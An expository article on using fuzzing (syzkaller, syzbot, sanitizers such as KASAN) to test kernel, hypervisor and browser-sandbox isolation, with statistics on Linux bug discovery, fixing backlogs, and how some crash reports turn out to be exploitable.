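# Fuzzing kernels, hypervisors and browser sandboxes, and how far software isolation can be trusted

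## Isolation boundaries and how fuzzing tests them

Software isolation means running untrusted code on the same computer as code and data that need protection, with software controlling what passes between the two. For example, a cloud company rents parts of one physical server to customers who may be competitors, and a browser runs programs from whatever page its user opens. An isolation boundary is an interface meant to stop code on one side from reading, changing or crashing what is on the other, except in permitted ways.

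Fuzzing is automated testing with huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. The name comes from a class project that Barton Miller assigned at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Miller's team fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them. Engineers have since fuzzed the operating systems, virtual machines and browsers that enforce isolation, and have kept finding bugs in them for more than a decade.

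### User mode, kernel mode and the four boundaries

Processors can run code in user mode, which is restricted, or kernel mode, which is not. *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), describes how operating systems use the two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode. If one of them tries to command the disk directly, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and can do whatever the machine can do. To open a file, a program therefore makes a system call, a request to the kernel. It puts the number of the service and the arguments in agreed places and executes a trap instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set at startup. The program can't choose that address, because it could then enter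 the kernel's code just past a permission check.

Isolating a process (a running program) requires a page table as well as modes. *User Mode I* (2026), a set of University of San Francisco course notes, explains that the page table maps the addresses a process uses to physical memory. Each process has its own page table and cannot access kernel memory.

To make a system call, a process passes the kernel a call number, some arguments and the data they point to. Most kernels offer a few hundred calls, compared with about twenty in early Unix. The kernel has to check everything it receives, and pointers (memory addresses) are the most dangerous part, as the University of San Francisco's *User Mode II* (2026) warns. For example, if a program asks to write a buffer to a file but gives an address inside the kernel's own memory, and the kernel doesn't check it, the program can copy out the kernel's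 secrets and usually those of every other process too.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, such as its own file tree and process list. It shares the host's kernel, so code inside it can make the same system calls as any other program, except those an administrator has blocked. Microsoft does not count its shared-kernel containers as security boundaries in its published criteria for which Windows flaws get a security update. It directs customers with hostile tenants to containers that each run in a virtual machine.

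A virtual machine runs a whole operating system, the guest, on what looks like its own hardware. The hypervisor is the software on the real machine, the host, that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from one another and from the host. A guest program's system calls go only to the guest's kernel, but the guest can reach outside software in other ways. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* that when the guest touches a device, the processor leaves the guest and software outside it imitates the hardware. The guest can send input to this software by writing to device registers or leaving data in memory for a device to fetch. It can also make a hypercall, the hypervisor's equivalent of a system call. In many systems, a host process called a virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU, sets up one virtual machine and emulates its disk, network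 card and other devices. Fuzzers have often targeted virtual devices because they process the guest's input outside the guest. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few devices, so that it starts fast and exposes little code. Firecracker is a monitor built for microVMs.

The browser sandbox differs from the other boundaries because hostile input meets two layers. A modern browser hands each page to a renderer, a process with very few rights that receives everything the website sends, parses the page's text and images, and runs its scripts. An attacker who takes over the renderer must still escape it, using only messages to the browser's more privileged processes and the system calls the sandbox allows. Microsoft's stated goal for its browser covers both the sandbox's native code and data and the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data.

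The attack surface of an isolation boundary is the code on the trusted side that untrusted input can reach. The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold, and it is usually much bigger. A kernel driver that no untrusted program can reach belongs to the trusted computing base but not to the attack surface, though a change of settings could expose it. The trusted computing base can also include people. Microsoft counts Windows administrators as part of it, so it does not treat the line between administrator and kernel as a boundary.

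### Two ways to misuse memory

Kernels, hypervisors and browsers are written largely in C and C++, where the programmer must make sure every memory access is valid. According to *MallocSan* (2026), which presents a tool for finding memory-access errors, major operating-system and browser vendors attribute 65–70% of recently reported vulnerabilities to such errors. Two kinds of error matter most here, and Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018) give a short example of each in *SoK*.

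An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past the edge of an object. Suppose a record has seven bytes for a user's name, followed by a flag that marks administrators, and the program copies eight bytes into the name. The last byte overwrites the flag. The program keeps running, and an ordinary user may now count as an administrator.

A use-after-free is an access to memory through a pointer after the program has freed that memory. Suppose a record holds the address of a function to call later, and the program frees the record but keeps a pointer to it. Another part of the program may then reuse the memory and fill it with data from an outsider. When the program uses the old pointer to make the call, it reads the function's address from that data, so the outsider can control which code runs.

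### The coverage-guided loop

Random bytes rarely get far into a program, because most programs reject malformed input early. Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with this by keeping the inputs that make the program run code not reached before. A toy program shows why that is worth so much:

```
read two characters
if the first is 'o':
    if the second is 'k':
        crash
```

A fuzzer that picks two characters at random, each with 256 possible values, needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 tries on average to produce "ok".

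Now give the fuzzer one saved input, "zz", and let it work in a loop. It picks a saved input, changes one of the two characters at random to a random value, runs the program and records which branches the run took. The chance that a change turns the first character into "o" is 1/2 × 1/256, or 1 in 512. Until then every run takes the same path as "zz", and the fuzzer throws the input away. After about 512 tries it hits on "oz", which enters the first branch. That is new, so it saves "oz" and mutates that next. The chance of getting the second character right is again 1 in 512. About 1,024 tries in all, then, and the program crashes, and the fuzzer stores the input that did it as a report. (This supposes that the fuzzer always works on its newest saved input. If it alternated between the two, it would need about 1,536.)

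With *n* characters checked one after another, the same reasoning gives 256*n*² tries with feedback and 256ⁿ without. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) works through the case of four characters, which takes 4,096 tries with feedback and about four billion without. The number of mutations each saved input needs is unknown in practice. In the paper's illustration of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, each saved input gets a fixed 65,536 mutations, so finding the four-character crash takes about 262,000 tries, far more than 4,096 but still a tiny fraction of four billion.

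AFL gets its feedback from a few instructions that the compiler inserts at every branch. They count each jump from one block of code to another in a small table. AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that the fuzzer adds an input to its queue if the input produces a new jump or a clearly different count for an old one. Running a loop 48 times instead of 47 is not a large enough difference. The same document reports a test on the Unix program patch, starting from a dummy text file. Blind mutation reached 228 blocks of code, and AFL's method reached 1,765 in a comparable number of runs. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, described running it on an image reader, starting with a file that contained only the word "hello". The fuzzer eventually produced valid JPEG images.

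The method needs some sign that an input is partly right, though, and some code gives none. If the toy program compared both characters in one step, "oz" would look no better than "zz". *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) contains a small constructed program with one such narrow check. AFL failed to pass it in 12 hours and about 311 million inputs, while the paper's own technique, which learns from earlier runs how to choose the next input, covered the whole program in 372 inputs. Nesting is also harder in practice than in the toy program, since the same bytes may feed both conditions, and a change that satisfies the inner one can break the outer. In the 13 real programs that *Matryoshka* (2019) examined, most of the conditions the fuzzer could not get past involved nesting. Newer fuzzers have techniques for both problems, but even a month of fuzzing is weak evidence about code behind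 a check that the fuzzer never passed.

Even among the paths a fuzzer can reach, it spreads its inputs unevenly. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small utility, exactly one input had run each of 30% of the paths it found, while between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs had run each of another 10%.

Kernels are harder to fuzz this way. Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* says that coverage guidance works best on a target that is self-contained, deterministic and fast, such as an image parser. A kernel carries state over from one call to the next and does many things at once, so the same input can take different paths on different runs. Useful input to a kernel is also a sequence of calls that depend on each other, rather than the string of bytes that is enough for a parser. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, was built largely to generate such sequences.

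### Sanitizers and oracles

Unlike the error in the toy program, most memory errors don't cause an immediate crash. A write one byte past a buffer may hit padding and do nothing, or it may damage a value that the program reads an hour later, when the fuzzer has moved on to other inputs.

A sanitizer is a set of checks added to a test build that report memory errors or data races (unsynchronized accesses to the same memory by parts of a program running at once) when they happen. The best known for memory errors is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues developed at Google and described in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). For every eight bytes of program memory, it keeps one byte recording which of the eight the program may access, and the compiler inserts a check of that record before each read or write. The tool surrounds each allocated block with a forbidden area called a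 red zone. It also holds freed blocks in quarantine, where access is forbidden, for a while before their memory can be reused, so that it can catch accesses through stale pointers. The first bad access stops the program with a report of where it happened, which lets a fuzzer detect memory corruption that might otherwise go unnoticed. The tool had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser by the time of the paper. It typically slows programs by a factor of two, according to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, so developers use it for testing and seldom in shipped products. Linux has a counterpart for the kernel, KASAN.

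It misses some errors, which Serebryany and colleagues list. A write goes undetected if it overshoots far enough to land past the red zone, inside another valid object. So does the use of a stale pointer, if the program has since allocated and freed enough memory to flush the quarantine. It also doesn't report the overflow from name to administrator flag described above, because both fields belong to one record and, as Song and colleagues note, tools of this type put no red zone between a record's fields.

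More generally, a fuzzer reports only what its oracle flags. An oracle is the rule a test uses to decide that something went wrong. Crashes and sanitizer errors are simple oracles that work for any program, but neither detects a kernel giving one user another user's file because of a faulty permission check, since no memory access was invalid. Testers can use richer oracles, such as comparing two implementations of the same thing or changing an input in a way that should not affect the output. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024) reports that such methods have succeeded on compilers and databases but notes that they may also miss some functional bugs. It adds that research tools have concentrated on memory errors partly because oracles for them are easy to obtain. Some of the 65–70% share may therefore reflect which bugs people have been able to detect.

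### From crash to escape

Bug counts lump together findings of very different weight. Four rungs are worth keeping apart.

The lowest is a crash. Many crashes come from a failed internal check and can't be exploited further, although a guest that can crash its host at will has already broken the isolation boundary, which is partly meant to prevent such crashes. The next is a memory-safety bug, where the program has demonstrably accessed memory it should not have. The bug becomes an exploitable vulnerability if someone on the untrusted side can trigger it and control the result well enough to gain something from it, despite defenses such as random placement of code and data in memory. The crash alone often doesn't show whether this is possible, so AFL has a mode that explores variations of a crashing input to help find out.

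The top level is an escape, an actual crossing from the untrusted side to the trusted side. The flaws an attacker needs depend on where they start. A local privilege escalation is a flaw that lets an ordinary user or process gain full control of the system it runs on. In a container, which shares the host's kernel, such a flaw in that kernel usually amounts to an escape. In a virtual machine, the same flaw in the guest's kernel gives control of only the guest, and the attacker needs a second flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor to escape.

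Not every flaw escalates in stages. A faulty permission check can let an attacker escape isolation without causing a crash or a stray memory access. In its severity classes for bugs, Microsoft also counts a guest that obtains the host's memory contents as having defeated the virtual machine boundary, even if the guest never runs code outside it.

It is hard to judge how secure a boundary is from the number of bugs people find in it. Each fixed bug is one fewer for an attacker, but frequent finds also show that there are many bugs for attackers to discover. Hu and colleagues count more than 9,300 vulnerabilities in the kernels of the main open-source operating systems since 2004, of which 3,300 date from 2024 alone, ten times the figure for the year before. The count rose because Linux's developers took over the assignment of vulnerability identifiers in early 2024 and began giving them out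 far more freely, not because kernels became ten times worse. Of at least 7,600 vulnerabilities recorded for Linux, the US vulnerability database rates some 1,700 as high-severity or critical. A lack of new finds is just as hard to interpret, because a fuzzer that has stopped reporting crashes may have run out of bugs or only out of ways to reach them. Only a formal proof can cover every input, and the one that exists for the small kernel seL4 has assumptions of its own.

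## Syzkaller and the Linux system-call interface

Linux has a few hundred system calls, but some of them cover many different operations. Yang, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *KernelGPT*, give the example of ioctl, which programs use to control devices. A program passes it an open file, a number that selects an operation, and a pointer to data whose layout depends on that number. Each device driver defines its own operations. Network sockets have similar calls, and drivers and sockets together make up more than two thirds of the kernel's code. A handful of calls therefore gives programs access to thousands of operations, most of them specific to one driver.

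Fuzzing such an interface with random bytes is almost useless. The device mapper, for example, is the driver that presents physical disks to the rest of the system as virtual ones. To list its devices, a program has to open the file `/dev/mapper/control`, which gives it a file descriptor (a small number that stands for the open file). It then calls ioctl with that descriptor, the command number 3,241,737,474 and a pointer to a structure in the driver's own format. The file name alone has 19 characters, so a fuzzer using random bytes would need around 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries to guess it. Coverage feedback helps little because the kernel compares whole names in one step.

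### Programs built from descriptions

Google engineers built syzkaller, which appeared in 2015, around descriptions of what each call expects. Developers write most of these by hand in Syzlang, a small language made for the purpose. A slightly simplified description of an invented driver for a lamp might look like this:

```
resource fd_lamp[fd]

openat$lamp(dir const[AT_FDCWD], file ptr[in, string["/dev/lamp"]], flags const[O_RDWR]) fd_lamp
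ioctl$LAMP_SET(fd fd_lamp, cmd const[LAMP_SET], arg ptr[in, lamp_state])

lamp_state {
    color       int32[0:3]
    brightness  int32
}
```

The top line declares a resource, a value that one call produces and others consume. Opening `/dev/lamp` produces an `fd_lamp` and the ioctl needs one, so syzkaller opens the file before it sends the command. The part of a name after the dollar sign is only a label, which lets developers describe the same system call separately for each operation. The argument types specify that the command is a constant, the data is a structure with two fields, and the color runs from 0 to 3.

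Syzkaller uses such descriptions to generate programs, which are short lists of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. It then runs the usual coverage-guided loop, mutating programs instead of strings. A mutation may change an argument, insert a call or delete one. Some setup is too awkward to express as a plain list of calls, so syzkaller also has pseudo-syscalls, described in *SyzHarness* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Each is a piece of ordinary C code that the fuzzer treats as a single call, for example to inject a raw network packet.

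Syzkaller gets its coverage data from KCOV, a Linux kernel feature. Like AFL, KCOV relies on code that the compiler inserts, but it records only the blocks that run on behalf of one thread. This filters out most of the kernel's unrelated activity, which would otherwise look like new coverage.

Syzkaller provokes errors and reads the kernel's log, but relies on the kernel to detect them, as Nogikh, a member of the Google team, explains in the conference slides *Syzbot* (2023). The sanitizer KASAN catches bad memory accesses, and others catch uninitialized values, data races and memory leaks. The kernel also contains many hand-written assertions and warnings. *SyzRetrospector*, a study of syzkaller's long-term record by Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, reports that sanitizers helped find 42% of the bugs it examined.

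A kernel crash brings down the whole machine, so syzkaller runs its programs in virtual machines that it can discard and restart. Because the kernel carries state over between programs, a crash may depend on something an earlier program did, which makes it hard to repeat. *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy in which syzkaller takes a snapshot of a freshly booted machine, runs one program and rolls back. After a month, the instance using this method had reached 3.6% more code than comparable instances and had found more than 60 bugs that no other instance found. About 75% of its bugs had a reproducer, a short program that triggers the crash again, compared with about 40% on other instances.

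To make a reproducer, syzkaller replays the programs that ran just before the crash, then removes calls and simplifies arguments for as long as the crash still happens. It translates what remains into C if it can. Syzkaller groups crashes into bugs mainly by the type of error and the function where it occurred. This can count one bug as several if it causes crashes in different places, or combine separate bugs that crash in the same place. Bursey and colleagues cite a study by Mu and colleagues in which 47% of the kernel bug reports examined duplicated at least one other.

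### A report on the ocfs2 filesystem

Syzbot is a service that runs syzkaller continuously. Since 2017, it has built new versions of the Linux kernel as developers change it, fuzzed them and sent reports of the bugs it finds to the kernel's public mailing lists.

Syzbot's list of fixed bugs includes "KASAN: use-after-free Read in ocfs2_dir_foreach_blk". KASAN caught the kernel reading freed memory in a function that walks through a directory in ocfs2, a filesystem for disks that several machines share. A program can reach that function with a few system calls that mount an ocfs2 disk image, open a directory on it and list the contents. The fix adds a boundary check to the function that validates directory entries, so the kernel had evidently been reading entries without checking that they fitted inside their block. On a damaged image, an entry can start so near the end of its block that part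 of it would lie outside. The memory past the end happened to be free, so KASAN reported a use-after-free, although the actual mistake was the missing bounds check. Mounting a disk image normally takes administrator rights, so an ordinary user may not be able to exploit such a bug.

Syzbot had a C reproducer for this crash. When a developer mailed in a patch, syzbot ran the reproducer on a patched kernel and reported on October 22, 2025 that it no longer triggered any problems. A dashboard snapshot from 438 days after the original report shows 114 crashes, with the patch in 22 of the 29 kernel builds that syzbot tracks. According to its documentation, syzbot closes a bug only once the fix has reached every build, and until then it files any similar-looking crash under the existing entry.

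### What the totals count

Figures for syzbot's total yield differ by more than a factor of two. Most come from the Google team's slides and abstracts for the Linux Plumbers Conference, a yearly meeting of kernel developers. These include the slides of 2023 and 2024, *Syzbot BoF (2025)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025), and the abstract *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026).

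| Year | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nogikh | about 17,000 | findings detected |
| 2023 | Nogikh | about 6,000 | findings reported to the kernel mailing list |
| 2024 | Bursey and colleagues | over 6,700 | bugs reported, of which nearly 5,500 patched |
| 2024 | Nogikh and colleagues | about 12,300 | findings "uncovered over the years" |
| 2025 | Nogikh and colleagues | more than 13,500 | bugs reported to the mailing lists |
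| 2026 | Nogikh and Wang | over 14,000 | findings reported to the public mailing lists |

These can't all be running totals of the same thing, because the 2024 figure of 12,300 is smaller than the 2023 figure of 17,000. The figures of 6,000 and 6,700 probably count bugs that are either fixed or still open. The 2024 slides give 1,226 open bugs, and adding the nearly 5,500 that developers had patched gives almost exactly Bursey and colleagues' 6,700. The 2023 slides record over 4,800 resolved findings, which would leave about 1,200 of the 6,000 reported still open. The larger totals may also include reports dropped because they were duplicates or mistakes, or because the crash stopped happening, but none of the sources confirms this. The change from 6,000 in 2023 to 13,500 in 2025 does not show that syzbot's output doubled.

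The count of fixes is the most reliable number. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She et al., 2026) collected 6,946 bugs that syzbot lists as fixed and linked each to its crash dates and the patch that fixed it. That is a lot of corrected flaws for one kernel, even if some were harmless.

Bursey and colleagues report that syzbot has found about 2.6 bugs a day over its lifetime, or some 950 a year. It reported 944 bugs from January to August 2023 and 1,479 in the same months of 2024. The team had overhauled the fuzzing engine in between and had also started fuzzing bcachefs, a filesystem that produced 144 findings.

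### How long bugs stay hidden

A quarter of syzbot's bugs took more than 738 days to find. This could mean that the fuzzer is slow or that it couldn't trigger the bug for most of that time, and the two problems need different remedies. Bursey and colleagues therefore split the time before each bug was found into a hidden period, when syzbot could not have found it, and a findable period, when it could have but hadn't yet. For bugs older than syzbot, they count from July 2017.

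SyzRetrospector finds when a bug first became discoverable by rebuilding the kernel, syzkaller and the call descriptions as they stood on past dates and fuzzing each combination. It uses a binary search to narrow down the date, then rolls back one component at a time to identify the change that exposed the bug. Ordinary fuzzing would take days for each attempt, so SyzRetrospector keeps only the twenty or so descriptions that the bug requires and starts the fuzzer from the known reproducer. Even so, analyzing 695 bugs took four and a half months. The researchers checked 50 of the results by hand and found 45 correct, with the others off by 19 days on average.

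About 32% of the bugs were never hidden. Ordinary changes to the kernel most often revealed the others (23% of all bugs), and many of these changes had nothing to do with bug-hunting. For example, a joystick driver used a stale pointer that usually led to valid memory, so KASAN reported nothing until an unrelated filesystem began to compress certain small objects and the pointer ended up out of bounds. A USB driver had mishandled some requests since 2015, but the requests failed silently. A developer added a warning for this in May 2021, and syzbot reported it two days later.

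New or corrected call descriptions revealed another 21% of the bugs. A memory leak in the filesystem nilfs dates from August 2014, but syzbot had no descriptions for nilfs until September 2020. It found the leak 57 days after getting them. In 14% of cases, someone first had to fix another bug that was crashing the kernel before the fuzzer could get further. Improvements to syzkaller itself account for 10.5%. Changes to sanitizers revealed only two bugs, mainly because the major sanitizers already existed when syzbot started and have changed little since. KMSAN, a sanitizer added later, did expose a new class of bugs.

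The median hidden period was 100 days, and a quarter of the bugs stayed hidden for more than 531. Findable periods were much shorter, with medians of about 15 days in drivers, filesystems and networking, and 8 days in the kernel's core directory. More computing power shortens only the findable period, because it doesn't help with a bug that no generated program can reach. In a small experiment with 39 bugs, three quarters of them turned up within 44 hours on 5 virtual machines and within 12 hours on 20. The median hidden period was 275 days for drivers and less than 15 for filesystems, since a driver may need emulated hardware as well as its own descriptions.

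The estimated findable periods are probably too short, though. The researchers began with 1,407 bugs and dropped about half, many because they did not reproduce quickly enough. Those were largely race conditions, which also take a fuzzer longer to find. A more basic limit is that the sample contains only bugs that syzbot eventually found, so it leaves out those still hidden. Bursey and colleagues got some evidence about such bugs by examining 30 recent kernel vulnerabilities from other sources, 13 of which syzbot could not have found.

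The share of bugs found by syzbot that had never been hidden rose from 28% in 2020 to 53% in 2023. The researchers take this as a sign that syzbot is approaching a "local ideal state", in which it catches new bugs soon after they enter the kernel. But work on descriptions had slowed since 2020, which would produce the same pattern because fewer old bugs would come into reach. The researchers grant that many bugs are probably still out of reach because nobody has written the descriptions needed to find them. The syzbot team warned developers in *syzbot dashboard*, its 2018 announcement of the public bug list, that if syzkaller found nothing in their part of the kernel, it most likely wasn't testing it.

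### New descriptions and new code

If missing descriptions hide bugs, adding descriptions should expose long-standing bugs. Yang and colleagues tested this with KernelGPT, which uses a language model to write the descriptions. KernelGPT gives the model the code that handles a driver's calls and prompts it for the device's file name, the command numbers and the data types. If the model needs another function's code, it names the function, and KernelGPT fetches the code and prompts the model again. KernelGPT then runs the descriptions through syzkaller's own checker and returns any errors to the model for repair.

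The device mapper driver is an example of what the model adds. SyzDescribe, an earlier tool that works by fixed rules, takes a device's file name from the field where drivers usually put it. The device mapper sets a second, rarely used field that overrides the first, so SyzDescribe produced a description for a file with the wrong name. The model used the second field, and its description led to three new bugs in that driver alone. In total, KernelGPT's descriptions led to 24 new bugs in a kernel that syzbot had been fuzzing for years. Of the 24, developers had fixed 12 by the time of publication, and 11 received identifiers as vulnerabilities. Syzkaller's developers asked for the descriptions, and some are now part of the fuzzer.

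Syzlang can't express some inputs. The kernel can run small programs written in BPF, a restricted instruction set, after checking that they are safe. These programs may call certain kernel functions by number. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, point out that Syzlang has no way to look these numbers up. Its description uses values from 1 to 5, while the kernel assigns numbers far outside that range. In their example, neither syzkaller nor a version of it that targets chosen code could trigger a bug reached through such a call.

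Even with an accurate description, syzkaller has many possible inputs to search. Li and colleagues discuss a bug in the ioctl that sends raw commands to SCSI disks, where the kernel accepted a command without checking its length. The fix rejects anything shorter than six bytes, but the crash needed a length of zero; a length of five only led to an ordinary error. The crash also needed a suitable device, a permitted command code and consistent transfer sizes. Most mutations break one of these conditions, and the kernel rejects them early. The fuzzer can't learn from coverage that it has met three of the four. Nogikh and Wang say that syzkaller generally has trouble reaching deeply nested code, even with exact descriptions and detailed coverage.

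New code is another source of bugs. In 2025 KCOV began to support kernel code written in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors at compile time, and syzbot began to fuzz that code. Nogikh and colleagues' 2025 slides report eight initial findings in the Rust versions of Binder and Ashmem, the Android drivers for communication between processes and for shared memory. These findings show that a Rust driver can still have bugs that a fuzzer finds quickly. The slides don't list the types of error, so it is unclear whether Rust's memory guarantees failed. The bugs could be deadlocks or failed assertions, which Rust does not prevent.

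The team has also started to fuzz changes before they enter the kernel. *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025) describes a pilot system that watches eleven mailing lists where developers post patches. For each set of patches, the system works out which kernel version they belong to, builds that version with and without them, and fuzzes for up to three hours, starting from saved programs that reach the changed code. It mails a report only if a reproducer crashes the patched kernel but doesn't crash the original in three attempts. Between August and early December 2025, the system reported 105 findings. It can't match about 13% of incoming patches to a kernel version. It also can't test code that syzkaller has no descriptions for, so it doesn't help with the hidden bugs.

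Finding bugs quickly matters because developers are more likely to fix recent ones. In 2025 figures from Nogikh, developers fixed 52% of the bugs that syzbot found within a week of their introduction and 24% of those it found after more than a year. Older bugs may also be less important or sit in code that nobody maintains.

### The backlog and the people behind it

Syzbot has produced reports faster than developers have dealt with them. In June 2022 there were 888 open reports, 577 of them more than a year old (Biggers, 2022, *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?*). Biggers, a kernel developer, thought that many concerned bugs already fixed, while others had gone to the wrong people or been forgotten, and proposed closing old reports automatically. According to a later message in the thread, syzbot had run for five years on the assumption that developers would work through its reports,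 but this wasn't happening because nobody was properly funding the work. By late 2024 the number of open bugs had reached 1,226.

Some bugs in the backlog have already been fixed. In a 2022 thread, *Why is this Syzbot issue still marked as open*, the filesystem developer Theodore Ts'o complained that a bug could stay on the list for almost three months after its fix, because some of the kernel versions that syzbot tracks take that long to receive the fix. This made it hard to see which bugs still needed attention, and made the statistics look worse than reality. Bai and colleagues also found a long delay. Across 3,371 fixed bugs, on average 35% of the time from first crash to closure came after the fix had gone into the kernel.

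On average, 51% of the time to fix a bug was spent waiting for someone to post a first patch, and only 4% was spent revising patches. Across all 6,946 fixed bugs, the median time from first crash to fix was 35 days, but 13% took more than a year and the slowest took seven and a half years. The median varied widely between parts of the kernel. It was 6 days for io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, and 212 days for BPF. These figures leave out bugs that nobody has fixed, so they make the process look faster than it is.

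Developers are also more likely to address reports that contain more information about the bug. In Nogikh's 2023 figures, they addressed 14% of reports without a reproducer within 45 days and 19% of those with one. The share rose to 39% when syzbot could also identify the change that introduced the bug, which it does by running the reproducer on older kernel versions. Some of that gap must come from the bugs themselves, because a crash that is easy to trace is usually easy to fix. Still, about 27% of the bugs that developers fixed never had a reproducer.

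Nogikh's slides also list complaints about syzbot from maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of the kernel. They said that it reported shallow problems, exercised code in ways no real user would, and added to the work of people who were already overworked. Some asked it to stop fuzzing their code. The team replied that many Linux distributions ship that code, so ignoring its bugs might not be right either. As a compromise, syzbot would show such findings on its website under a special label without mailing them, and maintainers could mark reports as low priority or turn off reminders. The team put some of the responsibility for shallow reports on the developers, saying that syzkaller would find more interesting problems if it had better descriptions and the easy crashes were fixed. Testing patches before they are merged was partly a response to the complaint about overwork.

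Since 2026 syzbot has also drafted fixes. A language model writes a patch, a human reviewer comments on it or approves it, and it goes to the public lists under the reviewer's name only after this review. By early August 2026 nine such patches had gone into the kernel, according to an abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026). That is very few next to a backlog of hundreds, perhaps because automated repair still fails on most difficult crashes. Bai and colleagues gave 80 difficult syzbot crashes to eleven automated repair methods, including two recent coding agents, and none correctly fixed more than five.

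The same maintainers are also getting reports from other tools. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux release stayed at about 500 for several years but has risen to nearly 2,000, and that AI systems found most of the recent ones. In *VEGA*, a message to the kernel mailing list, Tan (2026) wrote that one such tool had found hundreds of valid bugs since February, and asked how to report them without overwhelming the maintainers. Many of these reports consist only of text. Wu and colleagues found that maintainers had confirmed 9.3% of the problems raised by Sashiko, Google's AI reviewer for kernel patches, but 69.4% of those for which the researchers' own system had produced a working reproducer. The comparison somewhat favors reports with reproducers, since a false alarm can't have one. The researchers' system produced a reproducer for 49 of 100 recent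 Sashiko reviews, while a fuzzer directed at the suspect code did so for 9.

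## From kernel crash to root access

Some maintainers complained that syzbot reported shallow problems, and the same objection applies to bug counts in general, because most kernel crashes don't let an attacker cross an isolation boundary. They either require rights that an attacker doesn't have or stop the machine without giving anyone new access. Local privilege escalations, in which a user who already has limited access to the machine gains root access, are a much greater threat to isolation. Root is Linux's administrator account, and it can read and change almost anything on the machine, including the contents of every container.

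The share of kernel bugs that allow this depends heavily on which bugs researchers start with and how hard they try to exploit them.

### What separates a crash from an escalation

Whether a bug can give an ordinary user root access depends mainly on who can reach the faulty code, what the bug does to memory, and how reliably an attacker can trigger it.

Many bugs are of little use to attackers because the code containing them is hard to reach. Someone with the rights to mount a damaged disk image, for example, gains little from the ocfs2 bug. Other bugs are in drivers for hardware that few machines have. System settings also affect which code an attacker can reach. Many Linux systems let ordinary users create user namespaces, private environments in which they hold administrator rights over, for example, their own network settings. This lets them call kernel code that would otherwise accept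 requests only from administrators, so forbidding user namespaces reduces the attack surface.

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) classifies bugs as high-risk or low-risk by their effect on memory. A bug is high-risk if it makes the kernel write to the wrong place, call a function through a pointer in freed or out-of-bounds memory, or free memory that it shouldn't. For instance, a stray write might change the field that records which user a process belongs to, without causing a crash. Everything else is low-risk, including stray reads, warnings and failed assertions.

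The type of error is only a rough guide to a bug's severity, though. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Sultan Alsawaf (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in which the kernel wrote up to seven bytes past the end of a buffer while splitting network packets. The extra bytes all landed in unused padding.

An exploit's reliability matters to an attacker because a failed attempt can crash the machine and alert its owner. Some bugs appear only if two operations overlap within a very short time. Defenses such as random placement of kernel memory also make an exploit's results less predictable.

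An ordinary user who can crash the kernel at will can take down every container on a shared machine, but the crash gives them no data or control, and the machine can restart.

### Fuzzer reports that looked harmless

Syzbot names each report after the first error that a sanitizer or the kernel detected. Stopping at that error makes sense for fixing bugs, since the kernel's state is already corrupt and later errors are further from the cause, but the report then doesn't show what else the bug could do.

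Zou and colleagues describe a bug report titled "KASAN: slab-out-of-bounds Read in tcf_exts_destroy". While deleting a table in its network traffic code, the kernel could run past the end of an array and treat whatever lay there as another entry. KASAN caught the first bad read. Without KASAN, the kernel would usually crash a few lines later because the supposed entry contained nonsense. But if the memory there held plausible data, the kernel would write to an address taken from that data and then call a function through it. An attacker who controlled the data could take over the kernel. Apparently nobody noticed this at the time. Developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and it never received a CVE, the public identifier used to alert Linux distributors and others to a vulnerability.

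The researchers built SyzScope to find such cases automatically. It takes a bug's report and reproducer, then fuzzes variations of the reproducer, adding and removing system calls, to find other ways of triggering the same bug. Next, it analyzes the kernel's code without running it, looking for dangerous operations on the paths the kernel could take after the bug. Finally, it uses symbolic execution, which treats unknown values as variables and works out which values would lead down a given path, to check that the kernel can reach those operations. Fuzzing can trigger a different bug, so the researchers used that step only for bugs that already had a patch. If the patch also stopped the new error, the error had the same cause as the original bug.

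SyzScope analyzed over a thousand bugs that looked low-risk in syzbot's reports and found that 183 of them, more than 15%, were high-risk. Of these, 173 allowed a stray write and 42 allowed a call through a corrupted pointer, so at least 32 allowed both. SyzScope doesn't build exploits or try to defeat the kernel's defenses, so some of the 183 may be impossible to exploit in practice. It may also have missed other high-risk bugs because its time and computing power were limited.

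Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) found something similar with GREBE, a fuzzer that focuses on the kernel objects involved in a known bug instead of on covering new code. They applied it to 60 kernel bugs, and for 26 of them it produced errors that suggested more potential for exploitation than the original report did.

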